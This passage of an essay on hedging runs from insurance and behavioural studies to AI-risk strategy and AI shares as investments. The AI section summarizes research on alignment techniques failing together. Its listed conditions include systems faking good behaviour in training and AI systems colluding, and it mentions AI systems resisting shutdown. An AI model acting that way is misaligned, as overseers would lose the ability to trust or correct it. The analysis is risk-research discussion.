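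Peace of mind is harder to dismiss as a reason to buy cover, since $35 may be a fair price for a low deductible if it really spares someone a year of worry. But people could justify almost any premium this way, and the reason is weaker if the buyer worries only because she overestimates the chance of a claim. A reasonable test is whether she would still want the cover after seeing the average payout next to the price.

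### Samuelson's coin bet

People who decline small hedges often say that gains and losses even out in the end. Paul Samuelson examined that idea in *Risk and Uncertainty*. He once offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent for an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. After ninety-nine tosses, such a person would refuse the last one, whatever had happened so far. A hundred bets are therefore no better to him than ninety-nine, and by the same argument ninety-nine are no better than ninety-eight, and so on down to none.

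Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2.

| Bets | Average gain | Standard deviation | Worst result | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, $100 against $200 | $50 | $150 | −$100 | 1 in 2 |
| A hundred, $1 against $2 | $50 | $15 | −$100 | 1 in 2,300 |
| A hundred, $100 against $200 | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$10,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

Dividing the stake among a hundred independent bets cuts the standard deviation to a tenth and leaves the average gain unchanged. Adding ninety-nine more bets of the original size makes an overall loss just as unlikely, but it multiplies the standard deviation by ten and the largest possible loss by a hundred. A person with $5,000 who had to complete all hundred bets might be unable to pay.

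Rabin accepts the theorem but draws a different lesson from it. He thinks a hundred of these bets are so attractive that it would be crazy to refuse them. To refuse them consistently, the colleague would have to value a dollar about 800 billion billion times as much if he were $10,000 poorer. Rabin blames economists for applying expected utility to such modest risks. He doesn't blame the colleague, since a loss-averse person may turn down one such bet and still accept a hundred pooled together. Still, anyone who can easily afford to lose $100 would do well to take the single bet too. Samuelson himself warned in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly, since a person who finds the single bet acceptable at higher incomes may reasonably accept a long series.

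The same arithmetic applies to declining hedges. Suppose a household faces twenty separate risks like the $500 repair and could insure each one for $60 a year, or $1,200 in total. Without insurance, it loses $500 a year on average, with a standard deviation of about $490. Its losses will exceed the $1,200 in premiums in about one year out of thirteen. Over ten years it saves $7,000 on average, and the chance that insurance would have left it better off is less than one in ten thousand. Each extra uninsured risk still makes its yearly costs vary more in dollars, but the household can afford that because every loss is small and it saves $35 on average each time it declines a policy. The losses also need to be independent. If one burst pipe can ruin the boiler, the carpets and the computer together, that is a single larger risk.

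### Hedges that fail to pay

A hedge is worth less if it might not pay out. An insurer may reject the claim or go bankrupt, and a backup supplier may run short at the same time as the main one. Natural disasters are especially difficult to insure because an insurer's customers may all need money in the same week. *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster Insurance Policy* (Marcoux and Wagner, 2023) describes these disasters as infrequent, extreme and concentrated in one area, which complicates both the supply of insurance and the demand for it.

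A small chance that the insurer won't pay lowers the value of a policy by more than it lowers the average payout. The merchant with 3,000 rubles besides his cargo gains the equivalent of 119 rubles by paying 800 to insure it. If his insurer fails to pay one claim in ten, the average payout falls by 50 rubles, but the policy is worth 104 rubles less to him, because he may lose both the cargo and the premium and end up with 2,200. If the insurer fails to pay more than about one claim in nine, he should sail uninsured. Someone buying protection against a disaster should therefore ask what else would go wrong at the same time, and whether the seller could still pay.

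### Backup plans and effort

A backup plan can also make failure more likely, as the college coaches Duke criticizes believe. *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (Shin and Milkman, 2016) tested this in four experiments. Participants unscrambled sentences to earn a small reward. Before starting, some randomly chosen participants had to think of what they could do if they didn't get it. Those working for a free snack, for example, thought of other places on campus to find free food. The planning took no time away from the task, and they took no steps to carry out the plans.

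| Reward | Participants | Sentences solved, backup plan | Sentences solved, no plan | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free snack | 160 | 4.21 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 119 | 6.67 | 7.23 | 0.56 |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 368 | 6.80 | 7.14 | 0.28 |
| $1 bonus | 134 | 2.38 | 3.32 | 0.46 |

The two experiments with the five-minute task each had a third group. In one, the experimenters told this group about easy ways to save five minutes. In the other, the group brainstormed what to do with five spare minutes. Both groups did about as well as people with no plan, so neither a less valuable reward nor tiredness explains the result. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan said they wanted the dollar less, which accounted for part of the difference.

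These are small to moderate effects on a trivial task. Several of the comparisons only just reach statistical significance, so they call for caution, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Related studies give mixed results. *First Evidence for the Backup Plan Paradox* (Napolitano and Freund, 2017) found in one experiment that having a backup plan did no harm in itself, but that people who saw theirs as highly useful performed worse. The paper describes its support across five studies as "primarily correlative". *The importance of backup plans on perceived importance to succeed* (van Hettinga, 2022), a master's thesis with about 75 participants, found no significant effect on effort, commitment or performance. Its sample was too small to rule out effects of the size in the table, and participants were given a second chance instead of planning one.

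Outside the laboratory, Mlynski and Mueller (2024) followed 345 first-semester students at a German university. Some saw staying at home with children as an alternative if their career failed. Their commitment to their studies fell more than other students', but only if they had serious doubts about continuing. Students without such doubts stayed committed, and among them, having the alternative was associated with higher grades. The study was observational, so other differences between the students may explain these results. They suggest that people rely on a backup plan mainly when the first plan is going badly, and giving up may be the right choice for some of them.

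Even if the effect is real, a backup plan can easily be worth having. Suppose success is worth V, the fallback is worth B, and having the fallback lowers the chance of success from p to p − d. Ignoring the time it takes, the fallback is worth having if (1 − p + d)B is greater than dV. For an athlete whose chance of a professional career falls from 2% to 1.5%, the fallback only has to be worth just over half a percent as much as that career. For someone whose chance of promotion falls from 80% to 70%, it has to be worth more than a third as much as the promotion. The coaches are therefore giving bad advice to most of their players, even if they are right about effort. Shin and Milkman also expect no harm where luck or innate skill alone decides the result, and Duke mainly wants people to hedge against luck.

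### Refusing hedges that cost nothing

People also turn down hedges they should accept at almost any level of risk aversion. *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2016) found that supporters of American presidential candidates and of professional and college sports teams were very reluctant to bet against their own side. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, most Americans would refuse such a bet even if it were free, so that they collected money if their team lost and paid nothing if it won.

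Neither optimism nor a general dislike of hedging explained the fans' reluctance. Morewedge and colleagues attribute it to identity, because fans would learn something unwelcome about themselves by betting against their team. They found that people refused when the harm to their self-image outweighed the money. This is good evidence for Duke's view that people don't like to hedge against who they are. A refusal also isn't always a mistake, because a fan who would feel like a traitor is giving up money to avoid real distress, though perhaps less than she imagines.

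Identity is a less likely explanation for going without flood insurance. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk American flood zones buy it, although premiums are only two-thirds of what these homeowners cost the insurer. A policy that pays out $3,000 a year on average would cost $2,000, so even someone indifferent to risk should want it. Yet only about half of high-risk homeowners would pay as much as their expected payout, according to a summary of the work by Healthcare Economist (2025). Wagner's results don't point to government bail-outs or a lack of credit as major causes. Collier, reviewing similar findings, writes that the exact mechanism is still unclear.

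Regret, Duke's other explanation, can't alone explain why homeowners skip flood insurance but readily buy low deductibles. It would lead them to avoid both, since a flood policy looks like wasted money in every dry year and the extra cover from a low deductible also goes unused in most years. Duke is right that people pass up valuable hedges, but they also overpay for protection against losses they could easily bear. Someone who wants to hedge better could start by raising her deductibles and putting the savings towards flood cover.

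## Hedging across strategies against AI risk

Unlike a household that knows roughly how often pipes burst, people trying to prevent disasters from advanced AI don't know which dangers are real or which remedies would work. They often spread their efforts and call this hedging their bets. Most of it is diversification, because it divides limited effort among several kinds of prevention. True hedges, which would soften the damage if AI went badly, are harder to find.

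### Several strategies or one

Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that different teams should work from different assumptions, because nobody knew what form future AI would take. Researchers who expected it to resemble existing systems could test those systems, while others worked from first principles. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. One example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

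Some of that uncertainty has gone, since it is now fairly clear which companies and kinds of system lead the field. Much of what remains is political. The United States and China might agree to pause AI development, but not if they are at war. Rules that make AI companies disclose more would help in most futures, while methods for verifying a pause would be vital in some and useless in others. No single plan suits every future, but that doesn't mean people should divide their effort equally among plans.

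Suppose strategy A works only in world A, which has a 60% chance, and strategy B works only in world B, which has a 40% chance. If results are proportional to effort, putting everything into A scores 0.60 on average, while an even split scores 0.50 in either world. Only someone averse to risk would choose the split.

Returns usually diminish, though, because researchers try the most promising ideas first. If the score follows the square root of effort, giving a share x to A produces an average of

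0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

This is highest when a little more effort would add the same amount whether it went to A or B, which happens when x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. About 69% of the effort should then go to A and 31% to B.

| Effort on A and B | Average, proportional returns | Average, square-root returns | Square-root score in world A | Square-root score in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
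| 69% and 31% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With square-root returns, splitting between A and B raises the average return and narrows the spread of outcomes, so it makes sense even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The exact probabilities matter little. If the true chances were 40% for A and 60% for B, the 69:31 split would still average 0.67, compared with 0.40 for A alone.

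Some projects need a large effort before they achieve anything, so it is better to concentrate effort on them than to spread it. If the score is the square of effort, an even split averages only 0.25, while A alone still scores 0.60.

### One person and a whole field

A field reaches diminishing returns long before one person does. If the field already puts 80% of its effort into A, the next hour is worth a third more on B than on A, and one researcher's career is too short to change that difference much. She should therefore work only on B, which also moves the field towards the best split. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a post on a forum about doing the most good with limited resources, likewise describes specializing in one cause as a way to contribute to a diversified community.

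The post quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on choosing between ten worldviews, or sets of beliefs about what is true and what matters. He argued that even if one looked five times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it would be worse than spreading across all ten. With square-root returns, this is true only if the spread is uneven. If the best worldview is worth 5 and the others 1 each, backing only the best scores 5.0, while equal shares score 4.4. Giving about 74% to the best and 3% to each of the others scores 5.8.

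People with different worldviews can also disagree about whether a project does any good. The post suggests that Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI may have increased the risk of extinction. Suppose a grant to a careful AI company is worth +3 to someone who thinks the most careful company should lead, and −1 to someone who thinks the race itself is the danger. A grant to campaign for a pause is worth −1 to the first person and +3 to the second. Splitting the money equally between the two grants is worth +1 on both views, provided the grants don't undo each other.

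This suits a funder who can't decide how much weight each view deserves. But a funder who gives the first view a weight of w, and the second 1 − w, values the two grants at 4w − 1 and 3 − 4w. These add up to 2, so one of them is always worth at least 1. So a funder who can settle on a weight does at least as well with a single grant. A commenter on the post raised a related objection that someone with no idea whether a cause does good or harm has no reason to support it at all.

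Small donors face nearly constant returns, which is another reason to choose one charity. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, reaches that conclusion for simple cases but allows that there may be reasons to split donations in more realistic ones. He thinks choices that affect other people differ from choices that affect only oneself, and that donors should not be risk-averse when others' welfare is at stake.

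Snowden is responding partly to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In her theory, a cautious person gives the chance of doing better than the worst case less weight than its true probability. If that person squares the probability, for example, a 60% chance counts as 36%. In the two-world example with proportional returns, A alone is then worth 0.36 to them, and an even split is worth 0.50. Buchak applies this reasoning to charity, where it can justify dividing donations between causes that don't succeed or fail together.

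The argument for hedging is weaker for a donor whose gift is a small part of the total. If everyone else gives to A, a donor who worries about how the world turns out should give everything to B. If she still splits her money, she may care more about being sure that she personally made a difference, which can lead her to a worse choice. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to hold or collapse, and the world is worth 10 if it holds and 0 if it collapses. One charity adds 10 either way, so the world ends up with 20 or 10. Another adds 1 if the treaty holds and 21 if it collapses, so the world ends up with 11 or 21. The second charity's best and worst results are both better, at the same odds, but a donor who wants to be certain of having helped a lot will choose the first.

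### Safeguards that fail together

In the two-world example, only one strategy can work. Where several safeguards could each prevent a disaster, the benefit of combining them depends largely on whether they fail for the same reasons. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, and up to 10% of the time if they aren't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the usual argument for layers of protection relies on multiplying their failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

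If two safeguards each fail with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises that chance from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

A shared weakness also limits how much extra safeguards can reduce risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of conditions in which every safeguard of one kind fails. Adding more safeguards of that kind can never bring the risk below 5%. If the risk is currently 10%, adding a single independent safeguard that fails 30% of the time would cut it to 3%.

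Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such weaknesses in seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- developers can't or won't pay what it costs
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps
- systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour
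- AI systems collude
- training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others
- judging a task is about as hard as doing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

The table counts how many of these conditions could defeat each technique, according to Dung and Mai's own summary.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
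| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the good ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter the internal patterns behind concepts such as honesty | 2 |
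| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. Dung and Mai attribute this to the three techniques' shared training process. A company that used all three would therefore get much less protection than it would from three independent techniques.

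Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few of these weaknesses, but they are the two techniques developers are least likely to adopt. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a lot of human labour. Debate and representation engineering require smaller sacrifices and share only one weakness, the last on the list. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though it was still unclear whether debate works in practice.

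The paper describes its analysis, which is a checklist without probabilities, as highly exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail at different times. The summary and the discussion also disagree in places, for example on whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception. Still, the three cheap techniques share enough weaknesses that their failure rates should not be multiplied to estimate the chance that all three fail.

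Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for instance, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely. Such a backup is useful only if someone has developed it beforehand.

### Mission hedging

All these strategies are forms of prevention. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate that a planner acting for humanity should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI. This holds even if growing richer can make people better off without limit, although the planner might then also accept some risk of extinction for the sake of growth.

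Insurance can't replace spending to prevent an AI disaster, because a payout can't help people who have died. But an AI safety charity may need more money if AI advances faster than expected, while there is still time to prevent a disaster. Mission hedging means investing so that a charity has more money if its problem turns out to be worse. A climate charity might buy oil shares, and an AI safety charity might buy shares in AI companies.

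If the good that a dollar does rises in proportion to AI progress, the hedge is worth roughly as much as an extra yearly return of

ρ × σ(shares) × σ(progress)

where ρ is the correlation between share returns and AI progress, and each σ is a yearly standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.3 and standard deviations of 25% for the shares and 15% for progress, this comes to about 1.1% a year.

In a 2022 model, the correlation was 0.3 at best for a simple portfolio of AI shares, and mission hedging usually did worse than an ordinary optimal portfolio, the mix of investments with the best return for its risk. If an investor borrows to buy more of that mix, and it then earns five percentage points a year more than AI shares at the same risk, the 1.1% doesn't make up the difference. Mission hedging looked better for investors who can't borrow. It looked worse if the main effect of faster progress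 is to leave a charity's money less time to grow.

The model predates ChatGPT, and AI now matters far more to the stock market, so the correlation may have risen. But AI shares could still fall while the technology advances, for example if competition kept AI companies from making a profit. A charity holding those shares would then have less money just as the problem it works on got worse. A very sudden advance might also make the charity rich too late to hire anyone.

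### Where money will be useful

A household may also want AI shares because AI could take away its income. Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, and many workers have little other wealth. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models AI shares as partial insurance against this loss of income. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper to his specification.

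In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Because AI shares pay most when the household most needs money, investors bid up their price. If the leap has a 1% chance each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times.

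If a fifth of such leaps cause extinction, the multiple for AI shares falls to 20.5, because the shares are less likely to pay anyone. The insurance is also only partial, since ordinary investors can't buy founders' stakes and other private holdings. The model doesn't establish that investors are hedging, because high expected profits could also explain the high prices of AI shares.

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a post from spring 2026, describes the opposite choice. Its author, who once worked at MIRI, and their spouse had sold AI equity, partly because of beliefs about OpenAI itself, but mainly because they thought that if they were still around to enjoy the money in 2040, its shares would probably have become worthless.

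Keeping AI shares and selling them can both be reasonable, depending on the worlds in which money will be useful. Suppose there is a 60% chance of an AI boom and a 40% chance of a bust. AI shares triple in a boom and become worthless in a bust, while cash keeps its value, so the shares are worth 1.8 times as much as cash on average. But money is useless if a boom ends in extinction. An owner who is indifferent to risk should therefore sell if more than two thirds of booms end that way, because a boom that people survive is then less than half as likely as a bust.

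The answer changes for Chen's household, which values a dollar 3.2 times as much in a boom it survives as in a bust. It should own some AI shares unless nearly nine in ten booms end in extinction. But a boom might instead make everyone so rich that savings hardly matter. If a dollar is worth less than a third as much in a boom as in a bust, the owner should sell even with no risk of extinction.

Extinction affects the choice between shares and cash only because it is more likely in a boom. If it were equally likely in a bust, it would make both useless equally often, and would only be a reason to save less. The post's author also thinks that people should consider their overall chance of survival when deciding how much to invest in the future.

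Nobody can insure against extinction by betting on it either, because the winner couldn't collect. A sceptic could pay a pessimist now and get back a larger sum if the world survives, but the post's author doubts that people who expect to die would make sure they could repay. When the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, he locked money away to guarantee repayment, so he can't spend it even if he is right. A charity that mission hedges can avoid this problem only if it sells its shares and spends the money on prevention while there is still time.
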